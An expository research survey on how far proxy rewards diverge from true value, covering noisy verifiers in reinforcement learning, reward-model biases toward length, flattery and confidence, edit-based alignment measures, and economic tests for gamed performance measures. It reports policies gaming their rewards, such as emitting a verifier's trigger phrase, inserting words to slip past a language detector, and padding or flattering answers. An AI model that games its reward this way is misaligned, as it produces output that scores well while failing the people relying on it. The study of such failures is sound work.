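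The total error rate can mislead even when we compare two fixed errors. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. But final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model to estimate consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step brought runs that had stalled close to clean accuracy, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger, now alongside correct working.

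Some fixed errors give the policy little to exploit. A mistake in an answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time the question appears, but mistakes on different questions may be unrelated. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. With every entry wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after clean training, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two other competition sets. The model did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points over five tests when only 10% of the key was wrong. They also describe a study by C. Zhang in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems.

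### False positives and false negatives

The formula for J weights false positives and false negatives equally, but false positives can do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Rad and colleagues' experiments, a verifier with a J of 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when most of its mistakes were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier. The σ in Rad and colleagues' formula partly explains the difference. Suppose 90% of the policy's answers are wrong. A lenient verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.3, as does a strict one that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of right ones. The lenient verifier's scores vary more, so the group's rescaling weakens its signal more, and learning is initially about 40% faster with the strict one.

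Systematic errors widen the difference between false positives and false negatives. A false positive rewards the wrong behaviour, while a false negative only withholds a reward that the policy can often earn some other way. When Egashira and colleagues rejected all answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repeated English words that got past the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. A verifier that rejects every answer on some topic leaves no such workaround, so the policy learns nothing about that topic.

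Real verifiers make one kind of error more than the other. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, note that rule-based verifiers for maths tend to reject right answers in unexpected formats, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and Wang's team measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based verifier on MATH-500, against 16.2% and 33.6% for a language model. The team sends some of the rejected answers to a small second verifier, estimates the false-negative rate and corrects the training signal for it. This raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in their test with format-dependent errors, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The method also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when given the true error rates, because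 it assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right.

The lenient judges are riskier if the policy can find what they accept. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than one way, but training with the small judge gave far worse results than training with random reversals at a rate of 30%. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which a judge accepted answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning, and after training on it, 94% of outputs read "Thought Process:".

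### When random rewards seem to teach

Training on rewards that carry no information gives surprising evidence against Baker's ranking. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The expected gradient of a random reward is zero, so by the argument above, the model should have learned nothing from it.

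Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Clipping treats large and small updates differently, so errors that average zero before clipping may not average zero after it. They argue that this strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in code. A later study by Peter Chen and colleagues found clipping's effect too small to provide a training signal, and attributed the improvement to the strength of the starting model instead.

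Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse quickly. The original gains had also largely disappeared on a 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo models had gained little or got worse.

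Contamination seems the most direct explanation of the large gain, though the studies used different prompts and settings, and Gupta and Joshi still consider the question open. A developer who sees accuracy rise during training should at least compare the rise with that of a run trained on random rewards before attributing it to the proxy.

Random errors can also do more harm than J predicts. Lv and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B collapse when they reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4. Llama may be fragile in this kind of training, since its test score fell from a peak of 65.8% to 50.5% even with correct rewards in a separate experiment by Plesner and colleagues. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random reversals reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, without clipping, and restoring clipping in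 a short test recovered about 6 points. For a developer with a fixed budget, a mildly distorted verifier could easily be better than a very noisy one.

### Scoring the same answer again

A developer can separate noise from some of the fixed error without knowing true value. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = true value + error all scorers share + this scorer's own fixed error + noise

Changing one thing at a time between scorings isolates some of them.

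| What changes between scorings | What the variation shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Noise |
| The wording of the prompt or the judge's instructions | Fixed error that depends on the wording |
| The reward model, for one trained independently | Fixed error that the scorers do not share |

The developer should compare answers to the same prompt, subtract each scorer's average for that prompt, and put the scorers on a common scale, because a scorer's offset and scale do not affect the direction of the gradient.

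For example, suppose two judges score each answer ten times. Each judge's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the noise. The difference between the two judges' averages has a standard deviation of 0.85 across answers, so its variance is 0.72. Noise left in the averages accounts for 0.05 of that. Splitting the remainder equally between the judges gives each a fixed error with a standard deviation of about 0.58.

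The correlation between the two judges' averages also sets an upper limit on gradient alignment. If the part the averages share has a standard deviation of 1, they will correlate at 0.75. Each average's correlation with the shared part is the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87, and its correlation with true value can't be higher. This assumes that the judges are about equally good and that their separate errors are unrelated to each other and to true value.

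Scoring the same answer repeatedly reveals little about a deterministic scorer's errors. A reward model that returns 1.7 for the same answer ten times has no noise, but the 1.7 may still be badly wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct, rewritten answers. Two configurations of one program gave different verdicts on half of the answers. Rescoring with any one configuration would not have revealed these differences.

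If scorers disagree, training on their average reduces the errors they do not share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in gold reward shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of reward models, provided their errors average zero. Developers can instead score each answer with one scorer picked at random, which requires fewer scores per answer. Each scorer's own error then acts as random noise, so the expected gradient is the same as for the average, but training needs more samples to average out the extra noise.

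None of this addresses errors that all the scorers share. In the three-answer example, a second reward model trained on the same raters might give scores of 1.2, 1.9 and 0.1. Its scores would correlate at 0.99 with the first model's, but at only 0.36 with true value. Shared errors seem to be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges are worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave the effect of shared bias to future work.

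Finding errors that the scorers share requires judgments from outside the group, such as those of experts or a careful gold reward. Even a developer with a small budget should send the experts a random sample of the answers on which the scorers agree, because the shared errors are among them. The sample should give extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, which training will make more common. Sending the answers on which the scorers disagree is an efficient way to find other mistakes, since one study in the survey found that such answers were mostly wrong.

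## Measuring how the reward responds to edited outputs

Rescoring an answer only shows how much a reward varies by chance. To find out which qualities raise the reward, a developer can change one thing about an answer, such as its length, and compare the two scores. Repeating the test for every quality that matters gives the proxy's gradient, and judging how much each change is worth gives true value's gradient. This is the most direct way to estimate Baker's cosine for a reward model, and it needs no training run. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the edits, the judgments of what each change is worth, and the list of qualities.

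### A cosine from three edits

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give accurate, brief and candid answers. The developer defines a standard edit for each quality: correcting one factual error, cutting 100 words of padding, or admitting a real doubt that the answer had left out. The developer then gives each edit a weight, w, for how much they judge it improves the answer, and measures the response, r, which is how much the edit raises the reward model's score, averaged over many answers.

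| Edit | Designer's weight, w | Response, r | r/w | w × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error (accuracy) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Cut 100 words (brevity) | 0.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −0.18 |
| Admit a doubt (candour) | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.17 | −0.06 |

The last column sums to 0.26, and the two gradients have lengths of 1.20 and 0.79, so the cosine is 0.26 / (1.20 × 0.79), or about 0.27.

The ratios would all be equal if the reward valued the qualities in the same proportions as the designer. Brevity's ratio differs most from the others, so the distortion is greatest there. Training on this reward should mainly make answers longer, because length has the strongest effect on the score. It should also make them somewhat more accurate and slightly less likely to express doubt.

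Whether the answers improve overall depends on how easily training can change each quality. If all three are equally easy to change, the gain in accuracy outweighs the losses, and true value rises at first. But a model can usually add words more easily than it can get more facts right. True value falls from the first step if Baker's effort cost rises more than about 2.1 times as steeply for accuracy as for the other two qualities. If it rises ten times as steeply, the cost-adjusted cosine is −0.41.

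The size of each edit sets the units, and the choice of units can hide distortion here as well. Cutting 10 words instead of 100 would raise the plain cosine to 0.73. A sensible rule is to sample several of the policy's answers to the same prompt and make each edit about as large as the standard deviation of that quality among them. If the qualities vary together, the developer should include that as well:

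cos θ = w·Σr / √(w·Σw × r·Σr)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the qualities across the policy's answers to one prompt. If V and P are weighted sums of these qualities, the expression equals the correlation between V and P across those answers. This is the form of Baker's cosine that suits training with a KL penalty. Suppose each quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the policy's more accurate answers tend to be longer (accuracy and brevity have a correlation of −0.5). The cosine then rises from 0.27 to 0.47, because the longer answers that the reward encourages also tend to be more accurate.

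Small samples add further error. If an edit's effect on the score varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.1. The response to candour could then plausibly lie between −0.3 and 0.1, and the plain cosine between 0.14 and 0.40.

### Wang and Huang's index and procedure

Wang and Huang's distortion index, Dᵢ, is calculated for each quality using the same two lists. It is the effective weight that the trained system acts on, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, divided by the designer's weight, wᵢ. With λ at 0.5, the index in the example is 0.75 for accuracy, −0.5 for brevity and 0.42 for candour.

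Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. A developer judging a reward before training on it has no such behaviour to compare. But λ does not affect the ranking of the covered qualities, because Dᵢ rises with rᵢ/wᵢ at the same rate for each. The developer can therefore set λ to 1 and use the ratios in the table. Setting λ to 1 is also the cautious choice. With λ at 0.5, the effective weights have a cosine of 0.88 with the designer's weights, but only because the calculation assumes that the system already half shares the designer's aims.

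Their assessment has seven steps:

1. List the qualities that matter for the task, drawing on experts, published work and research with users.
2. Estimate the designer's weight for each quality, from expert scores or by eliciting preferences.
3. Measure the reward's response to each quality. For an open reward model, they propose automatic differentiation, in which software works out exactly how the output depends on each input. For a closed one, they propose perturbation, which means changing the answer and scoring it again.
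4. Compute the index for each quality.
5. Rank the qualities. A high index warns of too much effort, and a low one of too little.
6. Monitor the high-risk qualities more closely, or adjust the reward model.
7. Ask whether the system is capable enough to make its own outputs harder to evaluate. If it is, put a robust evaluation ahead of a broad one.

The last step depends on the conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, a system will spend effort on weakening its evaluation. Wang and Huang say they have not proved this.

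They do prove that a system puts no more effort than the designer wants, and usually less, into every quality that the evaluation leaves out. Their proof assumes that true value is a weighted sum with only positive weights, that the evaluation rewards every quality it covers, and that the system divides a fixed budget of effort. It also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The example breaks the second assumption, because the reward penalises brevity and candour. Effort cannot be negative in their model, so the system can at worst neglect brevity, whereas a real policy can pad its answers.

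Wang and Huang also claim that a higher index means more effort, but this holds only if the designer weights all the qualities equally. Suppose a minor quality has a weight of 0.1 and a response of 0.2. Its ratio is 2, against 0.5 for accuracy, but a system that follows the reward still has more reason to work on accuracy because its response is 0.5. The index is better read as showing how far effort departs from the designer's ideal.

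The paper reports no experiment and leaves controlled tests to future work. It shows that the index fits flattery and padding, which were already well documented. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for inspecting reward models that includes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's framework. That index scores how well a set of test cases covers each quality, so it cannot replace comparing r with w.

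### Changing one quality and nothing else

A developer could estimate how the reward responds to length by comparing the average scores of long and short answers. But long answers may also be better researched, and the comparison would count the effect of the research as an effect of length. Rewriting the same answer at a different length removes that problem. A language model can do the rewriting cheaply, but it tends to change other things as well.

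Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with these side effects by rewriting twice. For an answer that lacks the quality, their estimate is

response = average of [P(y₁) − P(y₁₀)]

where y₁ is the answer rewritten to have the quality, and y₁₀ is y₁ rewritten to lose it again. The original answer drops out. If the rewriter tidies the text each time, both versions are equally tidy and the effect cancels.

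They tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with one. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the corrections and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many errors they added, while the other two estimates moved away from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

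The method gives the right answer if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the quality under study. Length can easily break the first condition. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.2 for 100 extra words and adds 0.5 for an extra fact. If the rewriter adds 100 words and a fact when it lengthens an answer, and removes both when it shortens the answer, the estimated effect of the added length is an increase of 0.3, although the extra words alone lower the score by 0.2.

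The developer can correct for this by recording how much each edit changes every listed quality, then solving for the reward's response to all the qualities at once. The lengthening edit, which also adds a fact, raises the score by 0.3. An edit that adds only a fact raises it by 0.5, so the added length accounts for −0.2. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar when training a model to recognise qualities such as length and confidence. It includes a separate term for changes that all its rewrites share, so that the model does not attribute those changes to a named quality.

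Adding a quality can also affect the reward differently from removing it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. If the policy's answers rarely flatter the user, a developer needs to know the effect of adding flattery, since that is the change training could make.

### Which biases the tests find

Reber and colleagues found that several reward models responded much less to length than simple averages suggest, and concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of those averages. Later tests still find that length affects the reward, but the direction of the effect differs between models.

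*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method on 100 questions for each of five features. It tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the version formatted as a list in 89.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Three people also judged each pair, and over all five features the models' choice conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

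The strong preference for lists is not in itself evidence of distortion, because people tended to like the lists too. The reward models' choices conflicted with people's in only about 15% of pairs on formatting, the lowest rate for any feature, but in more than half on jargon and on vagueness. The commercial judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

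These percentages show the direction of a response but not its size, which is needed to calculate the cosine. A feature that wins 90% of comparisons by 0.1 points gives the policy much less to gain than one that wins 70% of them by 2 points. Developers should therefore record the average change in score as well as the win rate.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent:

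- **Length.** They compared wrong answers to school maths problems with right answers of about 170 words and padded right answers of about 480. An older reward model favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it so much that they often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length from the training data.
- **Confidence.** Opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.
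- **Flattery.** When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the models sided with the user in 24–63% of cases.

Shortening an output could therefore raise the reward under one reward model and lower it under another, so a developer cannot infer the effect from published results on a different model.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of answers, drawn from a public record of human votes, in which style conflicted with people's preference. The models picked the answer that people preferred in only 20–51% of cases. Liu and colleagues then edited the final layer of one reward model to reduce its response to superficial qualities, and trained two small language models with the original and edited versions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that training on the edited reward produced less padding and flattery, with comparable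 quality. This result supports the procedure's assumption that what a reward responds to affects what the policy learns. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained on a GPT-5 judge's verdicts wrote answers 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. This is weaker evidence for the same link, because the rewards differed in more than their response to length.

### Finding the designer's weights

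The designer's weights are harder to measure than the responses, since no model contains them. Wang and Huang do not say how to turn expert or user opinions into numbers.

A developer can set the weights by asking the designers about trade-offs. If they would accept about 330 words of padding to avoid one factual error, then cutting 100 words is worth 0.3 when correcting an error is worth 1. Alternatively, people can judge the same edited pairs that the reward model scores, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Reward models usually treat the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring output, and the developer can use the same rule to convert people's choices into weights. If 73% of people prefer the corrected answer, 57% the shorter one and 65% the more candid one, the weights are about 1, 0.3 and 0.6, as in the example. This method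 puts w and r on the same scale and measures both on the same edits.

But people's choices are not necessarily what the designer wants. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward made of weighted, named behaviours to the preferences of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Gemma had been guided by Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages flattery, but the fitted weight on flattery was positive. A designer who took that weight as the intended one would have concluded that a reward for flattery was well aligned.

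The same paper also fits a version that forces each weight to have the sign the designer intended. This prevents a weight's sign from being reversed but does not recover its correct size. Suppose the weight on candour in the example is estimated at −0.1 instead of 0.6. The estimated cosine is then 0.40 instead of 0.27, and forcing the weight to be at least zero only lowers it to 0.39.

Designers may also disagree. If one thinks users want more detail and gives brevity a weight of −0.3, the cosine for the same reward rises from 0.27 to 0.65. Averaging the two opinions would hide the difference, so it is better to compute the cosine for each set of weights and report the range. If the reward does badly under all of them, the team can reject it without resolving the disagreement.

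### Why an exact gradient can mislead

Automatic differentiation measures the response to changes that no writer can make, even though it looks more precise than rewriting. A reward model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient describes how the reward would respond to slight changes in those numbers. Real text can change only by whole tokens, and most points between embeddings correspond to no text.

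Suppose that moving a distance x from the current word, in the direction of the gradient, changes the score by 2x − 3x². The slope at the starting point is 2. If the nearest real word in that direction is at x = 0.8, the predicted gain from the slope is 1.6, but using the word would lower the score by 0.32.

Nadaf's tests give indirect evidence that this kind of error is common. For two reward models, he compared two estimates of how much each internal component matters. The first was the component's linear contribution to the score. The second was the change in the score when he swapped the component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The rank correlation between the estimates averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nadaf changed activity inside the model rather than editing text, so his results do not test embedding gradients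 directly. They do suggest that a developer should use gradients only to choose which edits to try, and should measure the reward's response by scoring the rewritten answers.

### Qualities nobody listed

Suppose the reward in the example also adds 0.8 for sounding confident, which the designer does not value and did not list. The cosine is then 0.19, not 0.27. If the designer dislikes unearned confidence and would give it a weight of −0.4, the cosine is −0.04, and training lowers true value from the start. Omitting a quality can also make a reward look worse than it is, if the designer values that quality and the reward increases with it. This is less likely, because designers tend to remember the qualities they want. They are more likely to overlook a quality that raises the reward but that they never thought about.

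Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced this problem by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores, with and without a penalty for long answers. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change as the penalty rose, so a developer who tracked only length and that test would have counted the penalty a success. Cutting length discourages hedging, and reward models often give hedged answers lower scores even without a length penalty.

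Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed from a fixed set of stored answers can rule out this outcome, even if the developer knows the true value of every stored answer. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and stored answers but different starting policies. Correcting the reward works as intended in one case, but in another it replaces one bias with a second and true value does not rise. Developers should therefore edit answers written by the policy they are about to train rather than answers from a standard benchmark.

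Some unlisted qualities are hard to imagine in advance. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlate weakly with how much a text resembles the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2–0.4 for some models. *RLAR* describes three reward models that trained a policy to use the same answer format on two maths tests that required different formats, and the policy scored zero on one test.

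The list also gets longer as the system gains tools. Wang and Huang argue that an agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to get right, because it must use each tool correctly and a fraction α of the pairs of tools interact. With α at 0.5, this comes to about 33 qualities for 10 tools and more than 660 for 50. They conclude that evaluation will fall behind unless its budget grows as fast. They reject the idea that a single overall score can cover all the interactions, because one number gives feedback on only one dimension. This argument is weak, because one score can respond to many qualities, as their own index assumes. The number of possible edits is a more serious problem for a developer who wants to test the reward's response to each one.

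*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for qualities missing from the list. The method generates explanations of why a reward model preferred one answer to another, tests them by editing the answers, and keeps the explanations that pass. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it produced six candidate biases, which were more specific than labels such as length or confidence. A developer can add such candidates to the list and measure how the reward responds to each.

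A developer can also estimate how much of the reward the list leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on listed features as the weights in the linear combination of those features that best fits its scores. The fit should compare answers to the same prompt. When they retested a published correction for length bias, the average correlation between score and length, pooled over prompts, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models penalised length after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before it.

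Suppose the listed qualities explain 40% of the variance in the scores. If the remainder is unrelated to those qualities and the designer neither values nor dislikes it, the cosine over all qualities is the cosine over the listed ones multiplied by √0.4, which reduces 0.27 to 0.17. The designer may value or dislike part of the remainder, so the true figure could be higher or lower. To find out which, the developer can ask people what is good or bad about the answers whose scores most exceed those predicted from the listed qualities.

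## Estimating alignment from records of past changes

A developer who tests a reward by editing answers learns only about the qualities someone thought to edit. A firm with records of how each of last year's changes affected its proxy and its profit can compare the two sets of effects without knowing which qualities produced them. This works only if the firm measures true value at least some of the time and future changes resemble past ones.

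### When a measure enters the pay formula

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose testing whether the association between a measure and true value weakens after an employer starts paying on the measure or gives it more weight. If the measure is distorted, the association weakens because workers begin doing things that change the measure without changing true value. The association can be measured by the correlation or by the slope of a regression of true value on the measure.

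A shop's monthly sales and profit figures illustrate the test. Real selling effort varies between months with a standard deviation of 1 and moves both figures equally. Each figure also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 1. The owner then starts paying staff based on sales, and they begin to pad the sales figures. The padding also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to real effort.

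| | Covariance of sales and profit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus, no padding | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Padding adds to sales and leaves profit alone | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| Each unit of padding also costs half a unit of profit | 0.5 | 0.19 |

Harmless padding lowers the correlation because it makes sales vary more, but it doesn't change the covariance. Costly padding lowers both because it raises sales in the same months that it reduces profit. Courty and Marschke therefore treat a falling correlation as evidence of distortion in general, and a falling covariance as evidence of gaming, meaning that workers raise the measure at the expense of true value. An earlier version of the paper, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), took a falling correlation as the sign of gaming.

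The covariance criterion assumes that incentives did not weaken overall. If the owner had also cut total pay for results, so that real effort varied 30% less, the covariance would fall to 0.49 even without padding. The correlation would fall too, to 0.33, because noise would make up more of both figures.

The test can also miss distortion. If the bonus doubles the variation in real effort but also introduces harmless padding, the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.73. So although a fall in the correlation is evidence against a measure, a rise does not rule out distortion.

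Courty and Marschke applied the test to agencies running job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which introduced new performance measures over time. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, report that training centres that met their standards typically received extra money, and that most standards measured levels of achievement, such as employment or wages, rather than the gains due to the training. A centre could therefore do well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway, which raised the proxy a lot but true value hardly at all.

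Courty and Marschke report evidence consistent with distortion, though later users of their test describe it as weak support. Other research on the programme is also consistent with distortion. The economist Smith concludes in a review that the standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings, and that they led to attempts to game them.

### Economic Value Added

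Firms choose when to adopt a measure, which complicates the test. Over a few years, the correlation between a measure and a firm's value is partly luck, and a board that sees a high correlation is more likely to adopt the measure. The correlation will then tend to fall towards its usual level through regression to the mean, even if no one changes their behaviour.

Sloof and van Praag (2014) studied this problem in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, using Economic Value Added (EVA), which is a company's operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital it uses. A company with $50 million of profit and $400 million of capital, charged at 10%, has an EVA of $10 million. They used the yearly change in EVA as the proxy and the return to shareholders, including dividends, relative to other companies as the measure of true value.

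Sloof and van Praag identified 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had put EVA into their board members' pay, mostly in the mid-1990s. At 71% of them, EVA was the only measure in the short-term bonus plan. They compared these companies with similar ones that did not adopt EVA, before and after adoption. One comparison matched companies by industry and size. The other matched them by the correlation between EVA and shareholder return before adoption, so that any fall in the correlation due to chance would be about the same for both companies in a pair. The table covers the eight years before adoption and the eight years after.

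| Matched on | Adopters' correlation | Controls' correlation | Adopters' change minus controls' change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size (34 pairs) | 0.295 → 0.070 | 0.012 → 0.104 | −0.317 |
| Earlier correlation (31 pairs) | 0.232 → 0.006 | 0.236 → 0.173 | −0.164 |

Matching on the earlier correlation halves the estimated effect. Regression to the mean therefore explains part of the drop, but adopters still lost far more correlation than matched controls did. The evidence for distortion is moderate. Both differences in the table are statistically significant, but with ten years on each side the second shrinks to −0.093 and loses significance.

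The adopters' covariance fell relative to the controls' in every comparison, and Sloof and van Praag conclude that board members gamed the measure. They argue that incentives did not weaken, since the share of executive pay that varied with performance rose. But more than three-quarters of each relative fall comes from a rise in the controls' covariance, and the fall in the adopters' own covariance was not significant at the 5% level. The case for gaming therefore depends on whether the adopters' covariance would also have risen without EVA. Sloof and van Praag also cite evidence about behaviour from a 1997 study by Wallace, which found that companies that based pay on measures like EVA sold more assets and made fewer new investments than others, though it is hard to establish that this reduced their value.

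Sloof and van Praag caution that EVA may still be less distorted than the alternatives. Their test can detect distortion in a measure, but it does not give a cosine for comparing that measure with others. It also works only after an employer has paid on the measure for several years.

### Choosing a proxy from many experiments

A company can judge a proxy before rewarding anyone for it by looking at the effects of changes it made for other reasons. Online companies have many such changes because they run A/B tests, which show a new feature to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. Shared shocks such as holidays and recessions can make a proxy's level correlate with true value even when their gradients differ, but they affect both groups alike and so drop out of the comparison.

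Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, use such tests to choose a proxy for a long-term outcome that is too slow or too noisy to decide the next test. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true long-term effect:

quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise ratio)

The numerator is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome across tests. The noise ratio is the variance of the error in the proxy's measured effect divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests.

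Suppose the true effects on proxy A correlate at 0.8 with the long-term effects and those on proxy B at 0.6, but A has a noise ratio of 1 and B only 0.1. Their qualities are 0.8/√2 and 0.6/√1.1, both about 0.57. With ten times as many users in the test, the noise ratios fall to 0.1 and 0.01 and the qualities rise to 0.76 for A and 0.60 for B, so the best proxy depends on the size of the next test.

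The square of this quality has the same form as the share of surplus in a contract with both distortion and noise, cos² θ / (1 + rs/|g|²). But here noise matters even to a company that does not mind risk, because it causes the company to launch the wrong changes. If the effects are jointly normal with mean zero, the proxy and the long-term outcome move in the same direction with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. That is about 69% for both proxies in the small test, and 78% for A and 70% for B in the larger one.

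The correlation in the numerator is closely related to Baker's cosine. Say that each test changes the underlying actions by a list of amounts d. If responses are linear, its true effects are f·d on true value and g·d on the proxy. If the changes average zero across tests and have the covariance table C, the correlation of the effects is

f·Cg / √(f·Cf × g·Cg)

This correlation is the cost-adjusted cosine with C in place of M⁻¹. The company can estimate it without knowing f, g or even the list of actions. But the actions the company happened to change, which C describes, may differ from those a worker finds easy to expand, which M⁻¹ describes. The correlation also subtracts the average effects, unlike Baker's cosine. That makes little difference in Tripuraneni and colleagues' data, where the average effects are at most a tenth of the spread.

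The method can also combine several proxies into one, with weights chosen to maximise quality. Two proxies that move together do not both get large weights, because the second adds little. As the test gets larger, the weights shift towards proxies that are noisier but better aligned. Because the weights cannot be negative, the method cannot use one proxy to penalise the padding in another.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, choosing weights for combining three proxies on part of the data and checking them on the rest. One proxy agreed well with the long-term outcome but gave a clear result in only 6% of tests. Another gave a clear result in 37% but agreed less well. The combined proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy and 0.28 for an earlier way of combining them. Under the bell-curve formula, a proxy with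 a quality of 0.30 gets the direction right about 60% of the time, so even with millions of users per test, their best proxy was a weak guide to any single decision.

### Errors that the two effects share

A company can only estimate the true effects in the numerator, and it usually estimates the effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome from the same users. If the group with the new feature happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both will look better. The errors in the two estimates are then correlated, so a proxy can appear aligned in a set of tests that had no real effects.

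Tripuraneni and colleagues remove this error by separating two sources of variation. The differences between users within a test show how large the errors are and how they correlate. Subtracting this error from the variation in measured effects between tests leaves the variation in true effects:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

They illustrate the problem with synthetic data. The true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome each have a variance of 0.01, with a correlation of 0.2. The errors each have a variance of 0.02, with a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a variance of 0.03 and a covariance of 0.002 + 0.014 = 0.016, so their correlation is 0.53. Subtracting the known error variances and covariance recovers the true correlation of 0.2. The method instead fits a statistical model of both the true effects and the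 errors, which gives more weight to tests with smaller errors. The correction matters in practice because many of the proxies in their data have errors with a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome.

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) questions whether removing the shared error helps a company that only wants to rank its candidate proxies. In his example, the true covariances with the long-term outcome are 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and the shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4. The measured covariances, 2.0 and 1.2, rank the proxies correctly with a gap of 0.8. Removing the shared error recovers the true values but shrinks the gap to 0.2. It does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of tests, so the company would need sixteen times as many tests to rank the corrected figures as reliably.

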